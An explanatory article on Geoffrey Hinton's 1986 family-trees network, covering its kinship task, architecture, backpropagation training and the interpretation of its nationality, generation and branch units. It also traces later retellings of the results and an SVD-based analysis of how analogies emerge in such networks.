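# The 1986 family-trees network and its nationality, generation and branch units

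## What was the network asked to learn?

The family-trees network is a small artificial neural network that Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, trained in 1986 on the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. Such a network consists of simple units, each with a numerical activity level, and connections through which one unit's activity raises or lowers another's. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training changes the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Hinton's network received a person and a relationship and had to pick out everyone who fit. Given Colin and "has-aunt", for example, it had to pick out Colin's aunts. In the trained weights, Hinton found units that seemed to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family. The network became a standard example of one that learns meaningful features by itself.

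*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) starts from a disagreement about what a concept is. On a structuralist view, a concept consists in its relations to other concepts, so the natural network has one unit per concept and keeps all the knowledge in the connections. On a componential view, a concept is a set of features, and the natural network represents it by a pattern of activity over many units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) uses apes to illustrate a practical advantage of patterns. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, the weight changes that store "chimpanzees like onions" also shift the network's output for gorillas, so the new fact spreads to animals for which it is plausible. Hinton criticized earlier demonstrations of this effect because the experimenter had chosen the similar patterns. He wanted the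 network to learn them from a list of facts alone.

In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over several units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton (1989) pointed out in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the field, that both terms describe a relation between a network and some vocabulary, so the same network can be distributed relative to one set of terms and local relative to another. For example, a unit that is active only for Italians is a local representation relative to the word "Italian" but part of a distributed one relative to the name "Sophia".

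*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a letter published in *Nature* on 9 October 1986, describes the same simulation. The letter is about the learning procedure, which it demonstrates with the family trees and with a network that detects mirror symmetry. Its main text covers the family trees in a couple of sentences, and the rest is in the captions. The conference paper explains the reasoning behind the design and gives most of the detail.

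### Twelve people, twice

The English tree has three generations. Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria's marriage to James joins the two branches, and their children, Colin and Charlotte, are the only grandchildren. The tree also includes Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, but not their parents.

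The Italian tree is the same diagram with different names. Roberto and Maria replace Christopher and Penelope, Pierro and Francesca replace Andrew and Christine, and so on down to Alfonso and Sophia, who replace Colin and Charlotte. No marriage or descent links the two trees. They are isomorphic, meaning that if you replace each English name with its Italian counterpart, every true statement about the English family becomes a true statement about the Italian one.

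Hinton turned the diagrams into propositions with three terms: a first person, a relationship and a second person. One of them is "(colin has-father james)", in the notation of his later lecture slides, *Learning to predict the next word* (Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky). There are twelve relationships. A question is a person together with a relationship, and many questions have no answer. For example, Colin has no wife and Christopher has no father in the tree. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999), who trained a different type of network on a variant of the task, list how many questions of each sort have an answer.

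| Relationship | Answerable questions per tree | People in the English tree who have an answer |
|---|---|---|
| father, mother | 6 each | Arthur, Victoria, James, Jennifer, Colin, Charlotte |
| son, daughter | 6 each | Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine, Victoria, James |
| husband, wife | 5 each | the five wives; the five husbands |
| brother, sister | 3 each | Victoria, Jennifer, Charlotte; Arthur, James, Colin |
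| uncle, aunt | 2 each | Colin, Charlotte |
| nephew, niece | 4 each | Arthur, Margaret, Jennifer, Charles |

Each tree gives 52 questions, for a total of 104 out of the 288 possible pairings of 24 people with twelve relationships. The figures for uncle and aunt look low because each of those questions has two answers. Relatives by marriage count, so Colin's uncles are Arthur, his mother's brother, and Charles, who married his father's sister, and his aunts are Jennifer and Margaret. Both 1986 papers count a question with two answers once, although the *Nature* paper calls the 104 items "triples". If each answer were counted separately, there would be 112 triples.

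There are few facts, and they are spread unevenly across the people. Arthur, Victoria, James and Jennifer each have six answerable questions, the two grandchildren have five each, and the four grandparents and two in-laws have only three each. But the facts overlap a good deal in content. If Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then James's wife is Victoria, at least in what Hinton called the "very conventional domain" of these two families. Hinton and colleagues express one such regularity as the rule that if y is the mother of x, and z is the husband of y, then z is the father of x. A program could search directly for rules of that form among a very large set of discrete possibilities. The experiment instead used a search through a continuous space of weights, with no rules written down.

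### The path of one question through the layers

The network has five layers, and activity passes only upwards. The bottom layer has 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship. The 24 feed six person units, which receive only the person's identity, and the 12 feed six relation units, which receive only the relationship. The person and relation units both feed a central layer of 12 units. The central layer feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible second person. Each group is fully connected to the group it feeds, for a total of 576 weights.

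The units between input and output are hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues define them as units whose actual or desired states the task does not specify. The designer decides how many there are and what they connect to, and training determines what each one responds to. In older machines such as the perceptron, an engineer fixed the intermediate units' incoming connections by hand.

Take "Colin has-aunt". Colin's input unit goes to 1 and the other 23 person inputs stay at 0; the has-aunt unit goes to 1 and the other 11 relationship inputs stay at 0. Each unit in the next layer then forms its total input, the sum of the activities below it, each multiplied by the weight on its connection:

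$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

Here $y_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ji}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. A unit can also have a bias, which works as a weight from an extra input that is always at 1. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns the total into an activity between 0 and 1:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 about 0.12.

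Because Colin's input unit is the only active one in its group, the sum for each person unit is just the weight from that input unit, plus any bias. Colin's six weights, one to each person unit, therefore determine the pattern of activity that represents him, and the layers above receive no other information about him. One can see how the network represents a person by reading that person's six weights.

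The relation units compute a pattern for "has-aunt" in the same way. The person and relation patterns are first combined in the central layer, where each unit sums over all six person units and all six relation units. In the lecture slides, Hinton and colleagues label the central units as the ones that learn to predict features of the answer from features of the question. The six units above them hold a distributed representation of the second person, which the output layer converts into individual people. For this question, the output units for Margaret and Jennifer should come on and the other 22 should stay off.

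Hinton called his choice of network somewhat arbitrary, one of many ways to do the task. He would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, including the relationship between two given people, but it would have needed three input groups and three output groups and would have learned more slowly. When a person had two aunts or two uncles, a network with some randomness could reasonably have picked one, but his was deterministic, so he required it to give both.

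The second layer was deliberately small. Hinton described it in 1989 as a bottleneck through which all the information about a person has to pass. With only six units for 24 people, the network has to represent each person as a pattern across the units. But even six units that could only be on or off would have 64 possible patterns, more than twice the number of people, so there would still be room for an arbitrary code that gives each person a different, meaningless pattern.

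### What the input leaves out

In a one-hot input, exactly one unit in a group is on. (The term "one-hot" came later; in 1986 Hinton described a neutral representation in which a single active unit stands for each person.) This makes all pairs of people equally alike. Colin's input differs from Charlotte's in exactly two positions, his unit and hers, and it also differs in exactly two from that of Francesca, an Italian grandmother. Nothing in the input indicates that Colin is young, male or English. The network never receives the names, so it can't use Italian spelling as a clue. The published diagrams print each Italian directly below the corresponding English person, but that arrangement is only for the reader. The output units use the same scheme.

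Hinton chose this encoding to make the problem hard. He noted that in everyday tasks, the features that help to express relationships are often apparent in the things themselves. For example, being male affects whether someone can be an uncle, and it also correlates with visible properties such as size and hairiness. He removed all such cues. He thought words were like his input units in this respect, since words with similar meanings do not generally have similar forms.

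Piercey and Dawson's variant used a less neutral code, which described each person with nine binary digits. Three digits identified the family, one the sex and two the generation, and the last three distinguished people of the same generation. A hidden unit that responds to generation in such a network may only be copying the two generation digits. Hinton's network had no such digits in its input, so it could learn about generation only from the pattern of who is related to whom.

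### Error and backpropagation

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The standard one, which both papers give, is the squared error

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c\sum_j (y_{j,c}-d_{j,c})^2$$

where $c$ runs over the training questions, $j$ over the 24 output units, $y$ is the activity that a unit has and $d$ the activity that it should have. Taken strictly, with targets of 1 and 0, this creates a difficulty, because the logistic function reaches 1 only for an infinite total input and the weights would go on growing without limit. Hinton therefore relaxed it. An output unit that should be on counts as perfectly satisfactory above 0.8, and one that should be off counts as perfectly satisfactory below 0.2. Outside those limits the error is the squared distance from 0.8 or 0.2. A total input of about 1.4 is enough to reach 0.8.

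Backpropagation calculates, for all the network's weights at once, how much a small change in each would alter the error.

1. Set the input units and compute the activities layer by layer up to the output. This is the forward pass.
2. For each output unit, take the difference between its activity and its target, $y_j - d_j$, or zero if the activity is within tolerance. Multiply it by $y_j(1-y_j)$, the slope of the logistic curve at that point. The product, $\partial E/\partial x_j$, tells how the error would respond to a change in the unit's total input.
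3. For each weight into that unit, multiply the product by the activity at the lower end of the connection. This gives $\partial E/\partial w_{ji} = (\partial E/\partial x_j)\,y_i$, the figure wanted for that weight.
4. For each unit in the layer below, take every unit that it feeds, multiply that unit's $\partial E/\partial x_j$ by the connecting weight, and add up the results. The sum tells how the error would respond to a change in the lower unit's activity. Multiply by the slope of the curve as before, and continue downwards from step 3.

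The fourth step is the important one for hidden units. They have no specified target outputs, but the sum in that step still gives each one a direction to change in, based on its effects on units higher up. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Hinton did not offer this procedure as an account of how brains learn, and he listed reasons it is implausible as one, including that it uses all the connections in reverse.

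In step 3, the derivative for a weight includes the activity at its lower end as a factor. Because the input is one-hot, Colin's input unit has zero activity on any question about someone else. His six weights therefore receive an error signal only from the five questions about him. If Colin and Alfonso end up with similar patterns, no single question has pushed both sets of weights together. The weights above the person units receive a signal from questions about everybody.

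### The published recipe

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and kept the other four as a test. The starting weights were random numbers, spread evenly between −0.3 and +0.3. Some randomness is necessary because the training procedure is deterministic. Two units in the same layer with the same connections and the same starting weights would always receive identical changes, so they would never come to do different jobs.

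One sweep is a pass through all 100 facts. The derivatives add up over the sweep and every weight then changes once, by the rule

$$\Delta w(t) = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w(t)} + \alpha\,\Delta w(t-1)$$

The learning rate $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step downhill, and the momentum $\alpha$ carries over a fraction of the previous step, so steps in a consistent direction build up speed. Hinton tried several values and settled on a learning rate of 0.005 with momentum 0.5 for the first 20 sweeps, then 0.01 with momentum 0.9. Under a steady gradient the step approaches $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$ times the gradient, so although the learning rate only doubles, this multiple grows tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986), the technical report Hinton refers to for these choices, explains why the early steps are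 kept small. The gradients are very steep at first and the weights tend to overshoot. Later the weights lie near the bottom of a long ravine in the error surface, where high momentum speeds progress along the ravine and damps the swings from side to side.

Hinton also used weight decay, reducing the magnitude of every weight by 0.2% after each change. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that did nothing to lower the error would shrink to about a twentieth of its starting size, while a useful weight would settle where the error gradient balanced the decay. The effect is the same as adding the sum of the squared weights to the error, so training has to keep both small. Hinton introduced the decay to make the weights easier to interpret, because the final size of a weight then indicates how useful it is in reducing the error.

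Training ran for 1,500 sweeps, changing each weight once per sweep. By then the weights were very stable and the network answered all 100 training questions correctly, with outputs above 0.8 for every right answer and below 0.2 for everything else. Without weight decay, the error became negligible after 573 sweeps. These figures are not entirely certain. Hinton's *Kinship* (1990), the entry for the data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, gives 500 sweeps, and cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, an unsigned rerun, lists as an open question why the original trained successfully with logistic units and squared error. Hinton was not particularly surprised that the network could learn its training examples. He was more interested in whether it had built sensible internal representations of the people, and whether it had used the match between the two trees to do so.

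## Which hidden units did Hinton name, and on what evidence?

Hinton interpreted the hidden units by examining their weights. His conference paper includes a diagram of all 144 connections from the 24 person inputs to the six person units, with one panel of 24 rectangles for each unit. White rectangles show excitatory (positive) weights, black ones show inhibitory (negative) weights, and the area of each rectangle shows the size of the weight. The twelve English people are in the top row, with the corresponding Italian directly below each. Hinton calls the 24 weights the unit's "receptive field" in the space of people, borrowing the physiologists' term for the part of the visual scene to which a nerve cell responds.

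In this layout, a unit that distinguishes the two nationalities has a top row that contrasts with its bottom row. If a unit responds to something that both families have, such as generation, the two rows match. Going by Hinton's description of the diagram in his 2012 online course, each row shows the men first and then the women, so a unit for sex would have a left half that contrasts with its right half.

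### From a weight to an activity

A person unit's total input for a given person is, again, just that person's weight plus any bias. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a unit has a weight of +3 from every grandparent in both families, 0 from everyone in the middle generation and −3 from every grandchild. The logistic function then gives these activities:

| First person in the question | Made-up weight | Activity with no bias | Activity with a bias of 2 |
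|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher or Roberto | +3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Arthur or Emilio | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Colin or Alfonso | −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The bias adds the same amount to everybody's total, so it doesn't affect the order in which the unit ranks people, but it can change what an observer would call the unit. Without a bias, this unit has three well-spaced levels, and "generation" is a fair name for it. With a bias of 2, it is strongly on for both older generations and mostly off for the grandchildren, and "not a grandchild" would fit about as well. Hinton's diagram shows the weights from the people but no biases, so it gives the ranking but not the exact activities. The signs are also arbitrary, because a unit with all its weights and its bias reversed would carry the same information, and the next layer could use it equally well after a matching change in its own weights and biases.

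Hinton wanted to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means, so he suggested simply listing the people for whom a unit is active. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and "old" is a label for one of them. He conceded in a footnote that units with in-between activities have borderline cases, and that clear-cut sets were a useful idealisation. On this view, the evidence for a name is how closely the people who activate the unit match the people the name describes.

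### The three readings

Hinton worded his interpretation of unit 1 most carefully. He thought it clear that unit 1, at least, is "primarily concerned" with the distinction between English and Italian, and that most of the other units ignore it. "Most" of the other five could mean only three, so one or two others may also respond to nationality to some degree. He concluded that an English person and the corresponding Italian have very similar patterns of activity, and that the network was using the match between the two trees to share structure between them.

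In the online course, Hinton added that all the panel's weights from the English people are positive and all those from the Italians are negative. If the 24 signs were coin tosses, a perfect split by nationality would occur in about one in eight million panels, so this reading doesn't require a generous interpretation of the weights.

For unit 2 Hinton dropped the qualification and wrote that it encodes which generation a person belongs to. The unit has an intermediate activity level for the middle generation, so it has three values and doesn't fit the idealisation of two sets. In the lecture he listed large positive weights for eight people (the four grandparents and their Italian equivalents), large negative weights for four (Colin, Charlotte and their Italian equivalents), and weights of roughly zero for the other twelve, who make up the middle generation. He stressed that nobody had told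 the network that generation was a useful feature with three values.

Hinton wrote that unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. The examples do not make this explicit either. He gave no numbers for how well any of the three names fits. The evidence in the paper is the diagram, which comes from one trained network.

### What counts as a branch?

Everyone in the trees has a clear nationality and generation, but not always a clear branch. If branch means descent from one of the two founding couples, Arthur and Victoria belong to Christopher and Penelope's branch, and James and Jennifer belong to Andrew and Christine's. Colin and Charlotte descend from both couples, while Margaret and Charles married in and descend from neither. So four of the twelve people in each family have no single branch by descent.

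The 1986 text does not explain how unit 6 treats these four, but Hinton's lecture largely does. He read out the English people with negative weights: Andrew, James, Charles, Christine and Jennifer. He described them as the right-hand branch of the tree, which is where they appear in the printed diagram. The list includes Charles, who married into that branch, but not Margaret, whose husband, Arthur, belongs to the other one. The unit therefore groups in-laws with the branch they married into.

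Colin and Charlotte are not on the list either, so their weights must be positive or close to zero. Hinton did not say which. If the weights are clearly positive, the unit groups the grandchildren with the left-hand branch, although they are just as much Andrew's grandchildren as Christopher's. A more exact description would then be "Andrew and Christine's household, with their children and son-in-law, against everybody else". If the weights are close to zero, the unit has a middle value for people who belong to both sides, much as unit 2 has one for the middle generation, and "branch" would be a better name.

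Hinton read out only the top row in the lecture. His general remark that most units ignore nationality suggests that the Italian row has the same pattern.

### Three unnamed units and a missing one

Hinton named no feature for units 3, 4 and 5, and he didn't say whether they were uninterpretable or idle. Elsewhere in the paper, he mentioned that weight decay sometimes causes two units to develop very similar weights at half the size, so an unnamed unit could in principle be a partial copy of another. But he didn't apply this to any particular unit.

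One can work out how much these units need to do. Suppose that the pattern for a person carried only nationality, generation and branch, with branch as the lecture describes it and the grandchildren on the left. The English family would then fall into five groups:

| Generation | Left-hand branch | Right-hand branch |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher, Penelope | Andrew, Christine |
| Middle | Arthur, Victoria, Margaret | James, Jennifer, Charles |
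| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | nobody |

Two people can share a pattern if no relationship has different answers for them. Christopher and Penelope can, because they have the same son and daughter, and of the two only he has a wife and only she has a husband. Colin and Charlotte can too, because they have the same parents, uncles and aunts, and only he has a sister and only she has a brother. They can share a pattern whichever side of unit 6 they are on, because their generation already separates them from everyone else.

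There are conflicts only in the middle generation. Victoria's husband is James, but Margaret's is Arthur. James's wife is Victoria, but Charles's is Jennifer. The three named features therefore determine the answers to 48 of the 52 English questions, and to 96 of the 104 overall. To answer the other eight, the six person units must also distinguish Victoria from Margaret and James from Charles, and do the same for their Italian counterparts. A single extra feature would be enough, such as whether the person has children or whether the person married into the family. Units 3, 4 and 5 may carry it, or it may lie in small differences between the weights of the named units, but there is no way to tell from Hinton's text.

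Hinton called it "initially surprising" that none of the six person units encodes sex. He thought the choice of relationships was probably responsible. All twelve relationships fix the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman and a nephew always a man), so the sex of the first person is redundant. The count above supports this explanation. The people in each conflicting pair, Victoria and Margaret or James and Charles, are of the same sex, so a unit for the first person's sex would not help with any of the eight open questions.

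The network did need the sex of the second person, which it got from the relationship. A second diagram in the paper shows the weights from the twelve relationship inputs to the six relation units, and Hinton described one of these units as "entirely devoted" to predicting the sex of the answer. Such a unit separates father, husband, son, brother, uncle and nephew from their six female equivalents. His wording is stronger than anything he wrote about the person units. He did not name a feature for the other five relation units, so there are four names in total for the twelve units of the second layer.

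Hinton added that a relationship like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the first person. Christopher and Penelope, for example, could no longer have the same pattern, because "has-spouse" would have a different answer for each of them. The features in the person units thus depend on which relationships the designer includes as well as on the people. With slightly different relationships, the same two families might have produced a unit for sex.

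### How the readings changed in the retelling

Most readers know these units from the *Nature* letter rather than the conference paper. The letter reached the journal on 1 May 1986, so it is not necessarily a condensed version of the longer paper. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the units in a figure caption, which gives the same three readings, including "primarily concerned" for unit 1 and the remark that most of the other units ignore nationality. The letter omits the intermediate level for the middle generation, the lack of a unit for sex, the diagram of the relation units and the second training run. Unit 6 encodes the branch to which a person "belongs" in the conference paper but the branch they "come from" in the letter, which changes the meaning of branch. The letter's wording excludes Charles from the right-hand branch, to which he can belong by marriage.

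In the conference paper, Hinton concluded from the network's success on new questions that the structure it had extracted agreed with the structure people attribute to the domain. In the letter, Rumelhart and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the network answers the four held-out questions correctly because its hidden features capture the underlying structure.

In his 1989 survey of learning procedures, Hinton dropped the qualification on nationality and wrote that unit 1 "learns to encode nationality". He also wrote that unit 2 encodes generation "using three values", restoring a detail missing from the letter. The survey's main text lists the features as age, nationality and branch, although the network had no information about anyone's age. Hinton stated the test more explicitly than before, writing that the aim was to see whether the components of the distributed patterns correspond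 to important underlying features of the domain. Each component is a single unit, so this is a claim about individual units as well as the whole pattern. The survey kept the letter's causal explanation but did not mention the missing sex unit.

The survey also numbers the branch unit 4 instead of 6, without explanation. The units may have been counted in a different order. In the lecture, Hinton located nationality at the top right of the diagram, generation just below it and branch at the bottom left. If the six panels stand in two columns of three, the bottom-left panel is sixth when counting down the right column and then down the left, but fourth when counting down the right column and then up the left. This is a guess, but the rest of the caption is so close to the 1986 version that a new numbering seems more likely than a new network.

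Hinton sometimes explained hidden units without using the family trees. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992), an article in *Scientific American*, uses a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 256 inputs, nine hidden units and ten outputs. A colour illustration shows the incoming and outgoing weights of all nine hidden units, but Hinton named none of them. He mentioned the 1986 work only to say that he, Rumelhart and Williams had shown that backpropagation could produce "interesting representations" in hidden units. He later argued that the brain seems to spread information over populations of active neurons, so that losing a few does little harm. This fits poorly with a code in which one unit represents everyone's nationality, though the article does not make the comparison.

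Hinton gave his fullest description of the family-trees network's weights in his 2012 online course. He kept the three values for generation and again left out the unit for sex and the three unnamed person units. His language was more direct than in 1986, and he said that the first unit "tells you" whether the person is English or Italian. The network found the features without labels, but he told his students that he had decided by hand how many layers to use and where to put the bottlenecks, to force it to learn interesting representations.

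In the undated *Geoffrey Hinton interview* for a DeepLearning.ai course, Hinton recalled guessing that one referee of the *Nature* letter would be Stuart Sutherland, a well-known British psychologist, and spending a long time explaining the work to him. He said Sutherland was impressed that backpropagation could learn representations of words whose individual features a person could understand, and he thought this was why the journal accepted the paper. This is one participant's memory of events decades earlier, and some of the details are loose. His example of a training item, that Mary has mother Victoria, does not occur in either tree. He also listed the features as nationality, generation, branch "and so on", but the 1986 papers describe no others for the person units.

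### From people to words

Hinton also described the task differently in the interview. In 1986 the network's task was to complete propositions about people, and the comparison with words appeared only in a footnote. In the interview he called the training items "little triples of words" and said the network had to predict the last word from the first two. The interviewer called the results very early word embeddings, and Hinton agreed. A word embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that represents a word inside a network. Hinton's biography on the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) page describes him as the first person to use backpropagation to learn word embeddings.

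Hinton's recent talks present the network as an early language model, a system that learns to predict the next word of a text. In the abstract of his keynote to computational linguists, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) promised a "forty year history of neural net language models". The abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025) page describes today's large language models as descendants of "a tiny language model from 1985". It doesn't mention the family trees, but *Hinton*, a listener's private notes on another Hinton lecture, identifies the model as the family-tree network. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a talk in Hobart, Australia, calls the 1985 model the direct ancestor of every current large language model.

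In these accounts Hinton bases his theoretical argument on the network as a whole, and no longer on individual units. He uses the network to reconcile the componential and structuralist views with which his 1986 paper began. It starts with relations, converts the symbols into features and uses the features to produce further relations. The Bristol abstract and the Hobart summary do not mention nationality, generation or branch. Hinton may still have discussed them in the talks, since both texts are short and somebody else wrote the second.

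The comparison with language models holds for the method. Both systems start with symbols that have no built-in similarities, learn a pattern of features for each, and let those features interact to predict a missing symbol. They learn by passing the prediction error back through the layers. In the interview, Hinton credited Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, with applying the same technique to ordinary English text.

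The 1986 network is a language model only in a loose sense, though. Its sentences all have three terms, and it predicts only the third, which is always a person. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, but this network has to switch on every correct answer at once. It also represents Colin with two patterns instead of a single embedding, one in the person units when he is the first term of a question and another in the layer below the output when he is an answer. Hinton defended such role-specific patterns at some length in the conference paper.

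According to the University of Bristol abstract, the model was so tiny that it was possible to see what features it had learned and how they interacted. The published evidence partly supports the claim about features, since three of the six person units and one of the six relation units are named. There is less evidence for the claim about interactions, because features of the person and the relationship are first combined in the central layer, and neither of the 1986 papers includes a diagram of the weights into that layer.

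## Why would training produce these features, and why in single units?

A feature such as generation is useful to the network if it helps the upper layers get from a question to the answer, even if no single unit is devoted to it. Whether one unit or several represent the feature depends mainly on the units' activation function and the pressure that training puts on the weights.

### Family relations as arithmetic

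Hinton explained why the features are useful in terms of what he called micro-inferences, small regularities that let the network infer a feature of the answer from features of the question. In his example, a unit in the middle of the network comes on whenever the first person is old and the relationship requires both people to be the same age, as "has-husband" does in these families. The unit then helps to activate "old" in the group of units that represents the answer. In another example, from lecture slides by Hinton and colleagues, if the person belongs to generation 3 and the relationship requires an answer one generation up, the answer belongs to generation 2.

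The central layer has only 12 units for 100 training facts, so it can't have a separate unit for each fact. Hinton also argued that devoting a unit to a micro-inference that applies to many facts uses its capacity better than devoting it to a single fact.

Three regularities cover a good deal of the task. The answer always has the same nationality as the first person. The relationship alone fixes the answer's sex. And if you number the generations 1 to 3 from the top, the answer's generation is

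$$g_2 = g_1 + s(r), \qquad s(r)\in\{-1,0,+1\}$$

where the shift $s$ is −1 for father, mother, uncle and aunt, 0 for husband, wife, brother and sister, and +1 for son, daughter, nephew and niece.

Colin is English, so the answer to "Colin has-aunt" must be among 12 people. He belongs to generation 3 and "has-aunt" moves up one generation, which leaves the six people in the middle generation. An aunt is a woman, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. But Victoria is Colin's mother. "Has-mother" has the same generation shift and sex as "has-aunt", so these rules give the same three women for both questions. Something else must exclude Victoria from the aunts, possibly whether the person has children, since Victoria does and the other two don't. The twelve relationships form six such pairs (father and uncle, husband and brother, son and nephew, and the female equivalents), so the relation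 units must encode at least one distinction besides generation shift and sex.

In the English tree, the three rules fully determine the answer to 14 of the 52 questions, those whose answer is a grandchild. They leave two candidates in 12 questions and three in the other 26. The answer to each of the 12 is a grandparent, and the family branch determines which of the two candidates is correct. Arthur's father, for example, is the grandfather on Arthur's own side. But branch is less regular than generation. Under the household reading from Hinton's lecture, the person and the answer are in the same branch in 28 of the 52 questions and in different branches in two, Victoria's husband and James's wife. The other 22 involve a grandchild, whose branch is unclear.

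Generation also suits the way a central unit computes, which is by adding up its inputs. Suppose a person unit's activity is near 1 for the oldest generation, 0.5 for the middle one and near 0 for the youngest, and a relation unit has the same three levels for "one up", "same" and "one down". Their sum is about 1.5 whenever the answer belongs to the oldest generation, whether the question combines someone from that generation with "same" or someone from the middle generation with "one up". It is about 1 for the middle generation and 0.5 for the youngest. A single sum therefore gives the answer's generation for every question, as long as the middle generation has the intermediate level, which it does in Hinton's unit 2. Nobody has published the weights that would show whether his central layer worked this way.

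Hinton and colleagues point out that features such as generation are useful in the person units only if the other bottlenecks use similar features and the central layer learns how they predict each other. Hinton compared this with the work of a scientist, who has to find the right terms, such as "acid" and "salt", before stating any laws, and then uses apparent exceptions to the laws to refine the terms. He added that a scientist would not normally be satisfied with a theory consisting of a very large number of statistical "laws".

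### Five codes per tree are enough

Regularities make a generation code convenient, but the facts don't require one. None of the papers makes the following calculation, but anyone can check it against the tree. As before, two people can share a pattern in the person units if no relationship has different answers for them. The English family then needs only five patterns:

| People who share a pattern | Answers to all their questions |
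|---|---|
| Christopher, Penelope, Colin, Charlotte | wife Penelope, husband Christopher, son Arthur, daughter Victoria, father James, mother Victoria, brother Colin, sister Charlotte, uncles Arthur and Charles, aunts Margaret and Jennifer |
| Andrew, Christine | wife Christine, husband Andrew, son James, daughter Jennifer |
| Arthur, Victoria | father Christopher, mother Penelope, wife Margaret, husband James, brother Arthur, sister Victoria, son or nephew Colin, daughter or niece Charlotte |
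| James, Jennifer | father Andrew, mother Christine, wife Victoria, husband Charles, brother James, sister Jennifer, son or nephew Colin, daughter or niece Charlotte |
| Margaret, Charles | wife Jennifer, husband Arthur, nephew Colin, niece Charlotte |

No relationship has two conflicting answers within a row, so the pattern and the relationship together determine the answer to all 52 questions. Fewer than five patterns would not be enough, because the tree has five wives with five different husbands, and "has-husband" needs a different pattern for each wife.

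The top row combines the oldest generation with the youngest, which works because no question applies to both. Christopher and Penelope have answers only for spouse and children, and Colin and Charlotte only for parents, siblings, uncles and aunts. For the same reason, the two grandchildren could instead share a pattern with Andrew and Christine, Margaret and Charles, or Roberto and Maria. The two trees together need ten patterns because their ten wives have ten different husbands, but some of those patterns could include both English and Italian people and still fit the facts.

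The familiar categories of nationality, generation and branch also sort the English family into five groups but, as shown earlier, leave four of the 52 questions open. Another set of five groups is enough to answer all 52, but it includes a group that has no familiar name.

The calculation shows what information has to pass through the bottleneck, but not how easily the layers above could use it. With the mixed group, "has-son" and "has-father" both lead from the same pattern to the middle generation. The pattern therefore has no generation number to which a fixed shift could apply, and the central layer would have to learn the group's answers as special cases. Hinton wrote that the real criterion for a good set of representations is that it makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. If he was right, training favours generation because encoding it simplifies the rest of the network's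 work, even though the network could do without it. But he didn't measure how easy the regularities were to express, and 12 central units leave some room for special cases.

### How separate families come to share structure

The two family trees have no people in common, so it is not obvious why training would give Colin and Alfonso similar patterns. Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied this with singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode consists of a pattern over the rows, a pattern over the columns and a number, the singular value, that gives the mode's strength.

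*A Critique of Pure Hierarchy* (McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe) illustrates this with a small table of animals and their properties. One mode has mammals, fur and four legs at one end, and birds, wings and feathers at the other. A second mode separates predators from prey, and cuts across the first because the mammals and the birds each include one predator and one prey animal. A mode is a direction in the relevant sense because it is a weighted combination that may involve every row and column of the table.

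In their first experiment, Lampinen and colleagues reduced Hinton's task to two small alphabets. The inputs were R, L and their Greek counterparts, and the outputs were P, D, S and their Greek counterparts. The network had to turn on the letters that the input can follow in a word, so R turns on P and D (as in "draw"), and L turns on P and S. The Greek inputs turn on the Greek outputs in the same pattern.

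A purely linear network can't keep any structure that the two alphabets share. Its final solution consists of the modes of the target table. Latin inputs are never paired with Greek outputs, so each mode either stays within one alphabet or separates the two. The three modes separate Latin from Greek, Latin R from Latin L, and Greek R from Greek L, so a linear network needs three hidden units.

Lampinen and colleagues then added a rectifier at the output, which replaces any negative number with zero. Most of the time, the network arrived at this solution, with the numbers as they stand before the rectifier:

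| Output | Input R | Input L | Input ρ | Input λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| δ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| σ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting the negative numbers to zero gives exactly the required table. For R, the network raises D above S, as it should, and also raises δ above σ, but it keeps both Greek outputs low enough that the rectifier sets them to zero. Only two modes remain, one for the alphabet and one for the distinction within it, which now applies to both alphabets. Two hidden units are enough for this solution, and the experimenters confirmed that a network with two could learn the task.

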